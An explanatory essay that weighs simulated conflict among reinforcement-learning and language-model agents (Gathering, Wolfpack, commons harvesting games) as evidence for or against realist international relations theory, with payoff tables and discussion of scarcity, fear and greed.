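# Simulated conflict among learned agents as a test of realist international relations theory

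## What realists predict and how a simulation could test it

Realism is a family of theories of international relations. Realists hold that states compete for power and security because no government stands above them, and that this competition can end in war even among states that would rather be left alone. The tradition goes back to Thucydides and Thomas Hobbes, and its best-known modern authors are Hans Morgenthau, Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer. Scholars have mostly tested realism against history, where the number of great powers, their weapons, their leaders and their grudges all change together, and no one can rerun events with only one factor changed.

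Over the past decade, researchers have also put artificial agents into small simulated worlds and recorded when they attack one another. Some are reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge of their world and learn by trial and error to collect reward. Others are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and prompted to choose actions. An experimenter can add a third player or remove half the food without changing anything else. How the results bear on realism depends on what the theory predicts and whether rival theories predict the same thing.

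### Anarchy, self-help and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority stands above the actors to enforce agreements or protect them, not that there is disorder. Each actor must therefore see to its own safety, which realists call self-help. Realists disagree about why self-help turns into rivalry. As Wendt (1992) summarises the split in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, classical realists such as Hobbes and Morgenthau blamed human nature, while structural realists blame anarchy together with the distribution of power.

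Structural realism is the easier version of realism to simulate because little in it depends on who the actors are. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz counts even nuclear weapons as a change within the system, because they altered how some states protect themselves but did not end anarchy. He treats democracy the same way, arguing that even if every state became democratic, none could be sure its friends would remain friends.

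Waltz claims to need only anarchy and the wish to survive. Mearsheimer argues in the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006) that these premises are insufficient, because states that want only to survive have no reason to fear each other unless one of them might be an aggressor. He therefore adds three assumptions: states can never be certain of one another's intentions, every state has some capacity to attack, and states act rationally. A state in trouble has no higher authority to turn to for help, so the safest course is to be very powerful, and states seek advantage at each other's expense.

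Realism has a defensive branch, represented by Waltz, and an offensive branch, represented by Mearsheimer. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest, calls defensive realists "satisficers". They expect states to struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure. Offensive realists are maximisers, who expect states to continue until they dominate their surroundings. A simulation could distinguish between these predictions by giving one agent a safe lead and checking whether it stops attacking.

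Both branches rely on the security dilemma, in which what one actor does to be safe makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet threatened every country with a coast, colonies or seaborne trade. The dilemma is more severe when being exploited would do an actor more harm. States are much harder to destroy than people, which Jervis cites as one reason international life is not nastier than it is. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what an aggressor intended, whereas Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to act sooner.

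An agent that leaves the game after one or two hits is closer to a person in Hobbes's state of nature than to a state, so a small simulation may well exaggerate the fear. Scope is also a problem, because Mearsheimer says that his theory covers only states. Artificial agents can therefore test the reasoning behind realism but hardly its account of world politics. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that offensive realism treats national survival as an absolute goal. A reinforcement learner has no such goal unless its designer supplies one. Otherwise, staying in the game is worth only the reward that the agent can still collect.

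### Greed and fear in three games

Game theorists reduce the choice between restraint and attack to a table with two options, cooperate and defect. Each player receives R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, for temptation. The game is a social dilemma if four conditions hold, in the formulation that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use:

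1. R > P: both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear. One of the two is enough.

The following tables give their numbers for the three classic cases. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

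Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
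| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both push towards defection. Defecting brings one point more whatever the other player does, so in a single round a rational player defects. The Stag Hunt contains fear but no greed, because T is below R and nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 4q and defecting 3q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better only when q is above one half. Two players who both want the stag may still hunt rabbits because neither trusts the other enough. Chicken contains greed but no fear. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and defecting is better only against someone who will probably give way (again, when q is above one half).

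Realism is most distinctive when it explains conflict by fear, because greed leads to fights under almost any theory. Conflict can also come from Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no common interest for anarchy to frustrate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats the advice to consider Deadlock first when one observes conflict. If simulated agents fight because peace gives them lower rewards, they are in Deadlock, and their fighting provides no evidence about the security dilemma.

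### Rival accounts

Oye starts from the same assumption of anarchy as the realists and asks why states nonetheless cooperate so often. He explains it by the payoffs, the number of players and the "shadow of the future", meaning the weight of later rounds in the present decision. Suppose that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. With the payoffs above, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting at once is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting once γ reaches one third, even without an authority to enforce it.

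The argument needs certain conditions. Players must be able to recognise a defection and to answer it, and international institutions can help by spreading information and norms. The payoffs must also stay roughly the same from round to round. A surprise attack breaks this last condition, Oye notes, because it changes the options left to the victim, and a decision about such an attack resembles a game played once. Simulations in which the first blow removes a rival or ends the game are of this kind, however many rounds the rules allow. (A related body of work, the bargaining theory of war, asks why two sides fail to find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.)

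Wendt denies that anarchy has any fixed effect. In his view, self-help is an institution that states built through their dealings with one another. He describes three kinds of anarchy: a competitive one in which each state counts another's gain as its own loss, an individualistic one in which states are indifferent to each other's security, and a cooperative one in which states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. To show that the absence of a world government does not determine in advance how the parties will treat each other, he imagines a first contact with aliens. People will probably respond with reassurance if the aliens arrive in one ship and appear to say that they come in peace, but not if they arrive in a thousand ships and destroy New York.

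Wendt concedes that one predatory state will get the better of a hundred pacifist ones, but he argues that the harm it does depends on when it appears. States that already identify with each other's security will defend the victim together, while states with a history of mutual suspicion will fail to unite against the predator.

Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, replies that Waltz never assumed that all states are aggressive. On his reading, Waltz allows for states of every character and claims only that the system stays competitive unless all or almost all of them become permanently peaceful. This reading seems fair, and it brings the two camps closer than their slogans suggest. Both expect a single aggressor to cause trouble among peaceful states, but they disagree about whether a history of cooperation protects those states.

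The last rival explanation again places the cause inside the actors. Johnson and Thayer (2016), in *The evolution of offensive realism*, argue that self-help, the pursuit of power and fear of outsiders are adaptive traits common among animals, especially primates. They suggest that states behave as Mearsheimer expects partly because humans run them. Reinforcement learners have no primate ancestors, so if they come to hoard power and strike first, evolved human nature is not necessary for that behaviour. It may still contribute to the behaviour among humans, and Johnson and Thayer themselves present evolution as a cause in addition to anarchy. Language models offer a much weaker test because they learn from text written by people.

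### Predictions that a simulation can check

The most basic claim is about enforcement. If anarchy causes fighting, the same agents should fight less once an authority protects them and more when it disappears. An experiment in which every run is anarchic cannot show this, however much fighting it produces. Comparing runs with and without an authority can also mislead if the authority fines attackers, because a fine lowers T, the gain from attacking, and would deter any reward-seeking agent whether or not it feared being attacked. Compensating victims is a cleaner intervention because it raises S, the victim's payoff, without changing T. If attacks then fall, fear was driving at least some of them.

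Waltz expects competition among many powers to be more complicated than competition between two, because uncertainty about strength multiplies and coalitions are hard to judge. Oye also expects cooperation to become harder as the number of actors grows, so a rise in conflict would not distinguish realism from the rival liberal theory. Part of any rise would also occur without agents becoming more aggressive, so the simulation should measure the attack rate per agent. For example, if each agent independently attacks with a probability of 20%, at least one attack occurs in 36% of two-player rounds and about 49% of three-player rounds.

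The role of the time horizon comes more from the theory of repeated games than from realism. If players know which round is last, defecting in that round has no later consequences. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thinks this argument has limited importance for real diplomacy, where no experimenter announces the final round. Agents that turn on each other under a known deadline are doing what repeated-game theory predicts, so their behavior is only modest support for realism.

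Communication is a better test because Mearsheimer says his theory would suffer "a mortal blow" if it were proved that states can communicate their intentions to each other. If he is right, unenforceable messages should do little to prevent attacks. If they prevent many, that would be evidence against offensive realism, at least in the simulated setting. Its defenders would answer that a simulated rival is unusually easy to trust. Jervis notes that a real rival may change because minds change, new leaders come to power, or new opportunities arise. An agent that keeps the same policy (its rule for choosing an action from what it observes) for the whole game poses none of these dangers.

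Structural realism's boldest prediction is that agents with different dispositions should come to behave similarly when placed in the same anarchy. After Fiammenghi's correction, the proper test uses mixed populations rather than comparing an entirely peaceful population with an entirely aggressive one. An experimenter would raise the share of peaceful agents step by step and see whether competition persists until nearly all of them are peaceful. To test Wendt's claim as well, the experimenter would introduce one predator early in some runs and late in others, after the rest have had time to cooperate.

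Scarcity is missing from this list, although it is the easiest variable to vary in a simulation. Realists predict that aggression rises with scarcity, but the same prediction follows from other premises. Hobbes, reasoning from human appetites, wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. Ordinary economics also predicts more aggression, because when food is short, each rival eats a larger part of what one could have had, and removing that rival is worth more effort. In a realist explanation, scarcity acts through fear. Jervis remarks that a starving hunter is likely to desert the stag hunt even if he trusts his companions, because one failure would kill him, and is even more likely to desert if they are starving too. To separate fear from appetite, one could make food scarce for an agent whose neighbour cannot attack. Any aggression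 that remains is not due to fear of being attacked. Without a control like this, a finding that hungry agents fight more is compatible with realism but does not favour it.

### Two designs and two kinds of agent

Researchers can measure the effect of structure by changing the environment while keeping the agents the same, or the effect of character by changing the agents in a fixed environment. Structural realists predict a large effect of structure and a small effect of character. Leibo and colleagues used both designs. They varied resources and rewards in two games, including Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play. They then varied properties of the learners, such as how much they discount the future. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changes the environment of language models. Two agents repeatedly choose between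 attacking and doing nothing, and separate variants add a third agent, announce that there will be exactly ten periods, or open a public message channel. All the games stop after ten periods at most, so the announcement changes only what the agents know.

"Keeping the agents" means something different in each of these studies. Leibo and colleagues train new learners in every environment with the same learning rule, and the policy is the result. Chupilkin gives the same trained models a different description of the game.

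A reinforcement learner of the type that Leibo and colleagues used, a deep Q-network, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, at first always and by the end of training one time in ten. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

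Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. The learner does not reason about its rival, which it treats as part of the environment. If the learner attacks often, it does so because attacking, or something that followed from it, has earned it rewards.

A language-model agent does no such learning during the game. In Chupilkin's set-up, it receives a prompt that states the rules, its role, the ranking of outcomes and the current period, and it returns an action, a message and a private explanation. In later periods, the program adds the agent's own earlier answers to the prompt, which are its only memory of the game. Its choice depends on the prompt and on what it learned in training, which may include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the works of Kenneth Waltz. The training-data confound is the possibility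 that a model behaves as a theory predicts because the theory was in its training data.

### Earlier simulations with hand-written rules

Long before agents could learn, political scientists simulated anarchy using rules of conduct they wrote themselves. In Axelrod's *Building New Political Actors* (1995), ten actors stand in a circle, each with a starting wealth between 300 and 500. Every year, three actors drawn at random may demand tribute. The target can pay 250 (or all it has, if that is less) or fight, in which case each side loses a quarter of the other's wealth. Each actor then receives a harvest of 20. The commitment between two actors rises by ten percentage points when one pays tribute to the other or they fight on the same side, and falls when they fight on opposite sides. Neighbours join wars on the side to which they are more committed.

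Axelrod ran the model five times, each for 1,000 simulated years. One population had three rich actors, continued fighting and a general collapse around year 900. Another had four rich actors and no fights after year 200. Both had the same rules and the same anarchy, and differed only in starting wealth and the order of turns. This counts somewhat against the view that anarchy determines the outcome, and fits Wendt's view fairly well.

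The model can explain little about why actors fight, however, because Axelrod chose their decision rules in advance. An active actor makes a demand whenever it can reach a weaker target, and the target fights whenever fighting costs less than paying. At first no attacker owns more than 500, so none can inflict more than 125 of damage, while tribute costs 250, so the first demand of every run must end in a fight. The program's source code, on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, has a numbered menu of rules for the defender, such as never pay, always pay and fight if cheaper.

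Other models of the 1990s were similar. In Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, agents gathered sugar on a grid. Under its combat rule, an agent could kill a poorer member of the other tribe and take some of its sugar if nobody in sight was rich enough to retaliate. Lars-Erik Cederman let states conquer their neighbours and absorb them as provinces, so the number of great powers was a result of the simulation instead of an assumption. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold has questioned what simulations in Axelrod's tradition can prove. He contrasts them with Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, whose core mechanism researchers can trace in real cities.

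Learning promised to remove one arbitrary element from simulations, the hand-written rule for when an agent attacks. The designer still fixes the world and the rewards, but may not expect the aggression or restraint that results. Leibo and colleagues had another reason to use learning. In a matrix game, defecting is a single choice, whereas in life cooperation and defection are long courses of action that agents must learn to carry out with partial information, while a rival is learning too. One may be much harder to learn than the other. A payoff table cannot show whether an agent keeps the peace because peace is more rewarding or because it never learned to aim.

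## Reinforcement learners competing for scarce food

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published two studies in which reinforcement learners competed for apples on a grid. The learners used neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, tiny by 2026 standards. The studies still matter because later researchers have reused their games, measures of aggression and often their explanations.

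### Gathering

In Gathering, the two-player game by Leibo and colleagues, each apple is worth one point and grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. A player can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Nobody gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples alone while the other player is out.

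Each player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and learns with its own deep Q-network, which chooses each action from the current view alone. Training ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each. The researchers repeated the training while varying how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. They measured aggression as the number of times a player fired, divided by the time both players were in the game.

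Agents learned to fire often where apples grew back slowly and tagged players stayed out for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training, and where the rate changed later, it almost always rose. (A low rate can be accidental. Late in training, one action in ten is still random and one random action in eight is a shot, so an agent that has learned never to attack still fires in about 1.25% of its steps.)

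The experiment shows that the same learning rule can produce peaceful or aggressive agents depending on the structure of the environment, as structural realists and economists would both expect. It cannot isolate the effect of anarchy, because no run included a central authority for comparison.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", but a longer removal also benefits the attacker, who gets more time alone with the apples. Any reward-seeking agent would therefore fight more when removals are longer, as the agents in the experiment did. A longer removal also makes being attacked worse, which according to Jervis sharpens the security dilemma. Because the experiment changes the attacker's gain and the victim's loss together, it cannot show whether agents attack out of greed for apples or fear of being hit.

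### When an attack pays

A simple calculation shows how much of this pattern greed can produce by itself. It is an illustration and not part of the study by Leibo and colleagues. Suppose that a field yields y apples a step and that one agent can collect at most k. Two agents share the field equally, so each collects min(k, y/2), while an agent alone collects min(k, y). Aiming takes c steps, in which the attacker collects nothing, and a successful attack removes the rival for N steps. Attacking pays when

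N × [min(k, y) − min(k, y/2)] > c × min(k, y/2)

The left side is what the attacker gains while the rival is away, and the right side is what the attacker gives up while aiming. The numbers below are for k = 1, c = 5 and N = 25.

| Apples per step (y) | Gain from removing the rival | Cost of aiming | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | +5.00 |
| 1.0 | 12.50 | 2.50 | +10.00 |
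| 1.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | +2.50 |
| 1.8 | 2.50 | 4.50 | −2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

When y is 2 or more, both agents collect apples as fast as they can, so neither gains by removing the other. Attacking breaks even at y = 2kN/(N + c), which is about 1.67 apples a step here. If removal lasts 100 steps instead of 25, the break-even point rises to about 1.90, so attacking is worthwhile even when apples are fairly plentiful.

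Below y = k, further scarcity does not change whether attacking brings a net gain, because the attacker's gains and losses shrink in proportion. Attacking brings a net gain whenever N is larger than c. That gain is greatest at y = 1 and falls as food becomes scarcer, because there is less to win. If greed drives the attacks, hostility should therefore change at a threshold between plenty and shortage, but not rise steadily as the shortage deepens. However, an agent in Gathering cannot starve, so the game leaves out the fear that motivates Jervis's hungry hunter.

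This calculation leaves out fear because it assumes the rival never shoots. If the rival might shoot, a player could also attack to protect itself. At y = 2, a player who attacks gains no apples and loses 5, but a player who is removed loses 25. If shooting now would prevent the rival's attack, it is worthwhile once the chance of that attack exceeds 5/25, or one in five. Aggression when apples are plentiful would therefore be a better sign of fear than aggression when they are scarce. Leibo and colleagues found little aggression when apples were plentiful, and where apples grew back faster than a player could collect them, even their more patient agents did not learn to attack. This is some evidence against a spiral of fear in Gathering, although agents with plentiful apples may never have been attacked often enough to make shooting first worthwhile.

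### Playing trained policies against each other

A social dilemma requires certain relations between the payoffs R, P, S and T, but the rules of Gathering contain no such payoffs. Leibo and colleagues estimated them from play:

1. They trained agents in worlds with plentiful apples and short removal, and counted the resulting policies as cooperators.
2. They trained other agents in worlds with scarce apples and long removal, and counted those policies as defectors.
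3. They drew policies from both groups and let them play a game in each pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the average rewards settled.

The researchers computed an empirical payoff matrix from these averages for every combination of regrowth and removal time they tested. Most of the matrices that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. T exceeded R because an attacker could take all the apples from a peaceful rival. P exceeded S because two attackers tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone, while a player that never fired got none.

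Fear in this technical sense means only that fighting back earns more than not fighting back, whether or not an agent worries about its rival's intentions. The cooperators were trained in a world where shooting was pointless, and some may never have learned to aim. Moving them to a world where food is scarce does not give them that ability, so their peacefulness there is not necessarily restraint. The matrix therefore compares two fixed policies and leaves out what a learner could do about an attacker, such as learning to dodge.

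Later researchers have kept the method but changed how they obtain the two groups. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games, cooperators are trained on a reward shared by all agents and defectors on individual rewards. A single defector in its open-field commons badly reduced what the others collected. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) replaces the trained policies with copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna. One line of the prompt instructs a cooperator to care about the whole group and a defector to disregard what the others earn. Both of its environments met the conditions for a social dilemma. These differences matter when comparing results, because a "cooperator" may be an agent from a resource-rich environment, an agent trained on a shared reward, or a model instructed to care about the group.

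### Wolfpack, patience and network size

The other game by Leibo and colleagues, Wolfpack, has two wolves, one prey and no weapon. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are near. The idea is that two wolves can guard a carcass against scavengers. Defecting means hunting alone, so Wolfpack measures coordination and has no aggression rate. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. In some runs they met before hunting, and in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrices included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

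Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on where the other player is, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, catching the prey alone is easy and arriving together is hard. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, even where both games produce the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

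More patient agents, which give more weight to future rewards, defected more in both games. This looks like the reverse of Oye's shadow of the future, in which patience supports cooperation. In Gathering, the likely reason is that an attacker stops eating now in order to eat more later. The earlier calculation can include this if each later step is multiplied by another factor of γ. Suppose that y is no larger than k, aiming occupies steps 0 to 4, and removal occupies steps 5 to 29. Attacking then increases the attacker's total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.87. The discounted gain is more than four times the loss at γ = 0.99, the study's default, but less than half the loss at γ = 0.8.

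A network without memory also cannot retaliate for an earlier attack once the attack is out of view, so an agent that looks ahead can expect apples but little of the punishment on which Oye's argument relies. The patience result therefore does not refute repeated-game theory. It illustrates that looking further ahead makes an agent better at plans of every kind, including attacks.

Agents that learned from a store of a million past steps defected less than agents with a store of 100,000, so more stored experience had the opposite effect to greater patience. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, more experience of the other player helps an agent learn to avoid the beam more than to aim it, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate. The agents' own traits thus mattered as well as the structure of their environment, even when the agents shared a learning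 rule and sought the same apples. These traits seem to have mattered least where food was most plentiful, since patience made no difference there.

### Twelve agents on a shared commons

In Gathering the experimenter decides how scarce food is, but in the other DeepMind study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the agents create the scarcity themselves. The study put twelve deep Q-learners in a field where apples grew back faster near other apples. An empty spot with no apples within two squares never regrew during that game. With one or two apples nearby it had a 1% chance of regrowing at each step, rising to 5% with three or four and 10% with more. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if all do so, the apples stop growing back. A single hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering,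 gave neither side points.

One agent's score says little about such a group, so the researchers used four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward of the group per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that 1 means equal shares.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect apples. In a game of 1,000 steps, an even harvest gives about 500, and a lower number means that the food ran out early.
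- Peace is the average number of agents that are in the game and not serving a time-out.

The peace measure is related to the aggression rate in Gathering, which tracks beam use, but the two are not interchangeable. Peace counts successful removals, so it doesn't change when a shot misses or when a threat keeps everyone away.

Learning went through three phases. The first, which the researchers call naivety, lasted about 900 games. Agents moved at random and ate the apples they came across. They found no benefit in firing and soon fired less, so peace rose while apples remained plentiful.

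In the next phase, called "tragedy", the agents had become good at finding apples and stripped the field about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. No agent could prevent this by eating less, because the others would have eaten what it left.

From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. Perolat and colleagues call this last phase maturity, but peace declined throughout it. Agents first learned that when apples were very scarce, removing a rival saved those apples for themselves. They then gradually began to shoot when apples were less scarce too. The field recovered because shooting put agents in time-out, where they could not eat, and this kept the number of active harvesters low enough for the apples to grow back. When the researchers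 repeated the training with the beam disabled, the agents often exhausted the field before the end of the game, and sustainability remained much lower.

Recovery therefore came from the violence, which limited how many agents could harvest at once, rather than from restraint, since each agent went on harvesting for itself. The agents seem to have learned to shoot when food was scarce, but they kept shooting when it was more plentiful, which complicates the claim that scarcity causes aggression. They may have kept shooting to avoid being shot first. They may also have been protecting unpicked apples, which help neighbouring apples regrow, so a rival who picks them reduces later harvests even before food runs short. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

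Perolat and colleagues also extended the payoff matrix to twelve players. They used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average rewards for tagging and not tagging against the number of agents doing each. After 3,000 games of training, tagging earned an agent more than not tagging, however many others tagged. The only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no agent could gain by changing its behavior alone, was for all twelve to tag. The group would have earned the most with five taggers and seven non-taggers, so individual incentives led to more tagging than was best for the group.

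### Territory and the one armed agent

In their most useful experiment for studying realism, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out with the beam. It collected more apples than they did and kept its own patch healthy, while the eleven unarmed agents stripped the rest of the field.

This is close to the control needed to test scarcity, in which food is scarce but the neighbours cannot attack. The armed agent attacked even though it had nothing to fear from the others' weapons, so its aggression must have come from competition for the apples. Armed agents may also act from fear when they face each other, but the experiment shows that fear is not necessary for one agent to exclude others from food.

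Defensive and offensive realism predict different behaviour from a state with a secure lead, which the armed agent also had. It had a monopoly on force but took only a corner of the map. This may be because an agent can eat only one apple at a time and has to be nearby to guard a patch, so a larger territory would have brought more work than food. Defensive realists might instead see a state that stops when it has enough, but the first explanation is simpler. The game was unlikely to produce the expansion that offensive realism predicts, because an agent gains no strength from the land it holds, whereas a state that conquers a neighbour can tax it and draft its soldiers.

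In a further experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided the field into regions. Regions with a single entrance led to greater inequality than regions with several entrances or a field without walls. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. On the basic map with single entrances, this lead eventually faded, but it lasted when one region was richer than the rest. Where the borders were hard to defend, learning first brought no lasting advantage. The researchers compared equality across these maps, so the results show who benefits from a defensible border but not whether such borders reduce fighting.

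Players can divide territory without using force. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise a program that controlled all ten players in a larger version of Gathering. Before each revision, the models saw either the last version's average score alone or that score along with measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With the fuller feedback, they wrote programs that divided the map so that each player collected the apples nearest to it, and no player fired. When they saw only the score, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves.

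The fuller feedback raised the harvest only slightly. When Gemini wrote the programs, the group collected 4.59 apples a step with it and 4.58 without it. When Claude wrote them, the figures were 3.53 and 3.47. All ten players ran the same program, which the models wrote to raise the average score. Shooting another player only moved apples from one copy of the program to another, so combat had no purpose. Peaceful borders are easy to achieve under those conditions, so the finding carries over poorly to rivals that each keep their own apples.

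### Does the commons recover without the original learners?

Agents in the commons game do not always reach the third phase, recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduces the collapse and later recovery with deep Q-learners, but its agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) overharvested, ruined the field and never recovered, even with prolonged training. PPO is a newer method that adjusts an agent's action probabilities directly and learns only from recent experience. The incentives were the same for both kinds of learner, so recovery depends on how the agents learn as well as on the structure of the world.

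Even deep Q-learning does not guarantee recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten deep Q-learners with the beam for 10,000 games in Harvest, a version of the same commons. The average harvest per agent peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, as would happen if agents ate steadily and the food ran out a little after the middle of the game. There was no third phase. The agents saw only five squares in each direction, while those of Perolat and colleagues saw twenty squares ahead. Their shorter view may have made it harder to control a patch, although the studies differ in other ways too.

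Wu's main experiment gave agents a reputation. Agents lowered their opinion of any agent they saw eat one of the last apples or shoot an agent in good standing, and in some versions they shared these opinions. Harvests rose above 110 apples per agent, and the groups were more peaceful than those without reputations. Peace and a healthy field can therefore coexist, whereas in the 2017 experiment one rose as the other fell.

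However, each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was also added to its reward at every step. Over 1,000 steps, a perfect reputation was worth up to 1,000 points, far more than an agent could realistically earn by eating apples. The experimenters also decided how agents earned their reputations, and they counted overharvesting and unprovoked shooting as bad. The agents were largely learning to follow built-in rules that rewarded approved behavior, which is closer to obeying an authority than to keeping peace under anarchy.

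Agents can also preserve the field through better foresight. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed two agents beside a single patch of apples, with slower regrowth and fewer apples per agent than in earlier versions of the game. Agents using DreamerV2, which learns to predict how the world will develop and plans from those predictions, waited for more apples to grow when only one was left. Agents using PPO or a version of deep Q-learning with memory ate the patch bare within the same 2,000 games of training.

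The predictions of the agents with foresight included shooting the other player. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as the agents having learned that a smaller population leaves more food. The evidence consists of selected predictions and videos, without a count of attacks at different levels of scarcity. Still, it shows that an agent can limit its harvest of apples while attacking its rival, so a sustainable harvest doesn't prove that the agents are peaceful.

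Small details of the rules can matter as much as the learning method. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of Gathering in which two agents could remove each other in the same step. Pairs of agents kept each other locked out, so neither collected anything, until the researchers changed the rule. An observer who knew only the aggression rate might have mistaken this for a deep-seated rivalry.

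### Whether scarcity still raises aggression

The scarcity effect holds in Gathering and fits the incentives there, but later work only loosely supports it as a general rule. Most follow-up studies changed the learner or the reward, not the food supply. In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing the effect in a much larger population. They placed either 230 or 630 agents in a world with 160 pieces of food. The smaller population lost about 1% of its agents, leaving 227, while the larger lost 22%, leaving 490. Agents near the food rushed to eat it, while those further away began killing others. This fits the attack calculation, because an agent that cannot reach food gives up little by stopping to fight.

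With 630 agents, food was scarcer, but each agent also had more targets within reach and more partners to attack with. According to the paper's appendix, an agent lost 0.1 points for attacking alone but gained 1 point for attacking as part of a group. Crowding therefore made the rewarded kind of attack easier, regardless of its effect on the food supply. To show what scarcity did, the experiment would need to keep the population fixed and vary the amount of food. All agents also shared one policy, which the researchers trained to increase the population's total reward, so the killing cannot count as the behaviour of independent rivals.

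The effect of the attacker's prize has better support, which comes from a very different kind of agent. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations that had no set reward. Agents that gathered enough resources copied themselves with slight changes, and those that ran out died. An attack normally killed every agent in a block of nine squares, and the attacker could then eat what they had carried. When the researchers halved the damage, so that a healthy agent survived one attack, attacks became much rarer and the population grew. Halving the damage again changed little more. Weaker attacks were less useful to the attacker, much as attacks in Gathering were less useful when they removed a rival for less time. Bejjani and colleagues varied the density of food only in worlds where agents could not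 attack, so their experiments do not test how scarcity affects attacks.

A falling attack rate does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Agents that could see a nine-by-nine area attacked about half as often as blind ones, at 0.015 against 0.032 attacks per agent per step. But their attacks were more accurate, killing 0.73 agents on average, compared with 0.31 for the blind agents. Multiplying the averages gives roughly one kill per hundred agent-steps in both populations.

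Scarcity can also produce responses other than attack. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), the simulated prey inherited how rewarding they found the company of other prey. When food grew back more slowly, a larger share of them evolved to prefer being alone, apparently because spreading out helped them find food. The comparison is rough, since many populations died out and the analysis keeps only five runs for each of the scarcer and richer settings. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learned to trade only when food was neither too scarce nor too plentiful. When it was too scarce, they ate it before they could trade, and when it was too plentiful, they had no need to trade. Players in Gathering have nothing to trade and share one small field, so they can respond to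 a shortage only by collecting faster or removing the rival.

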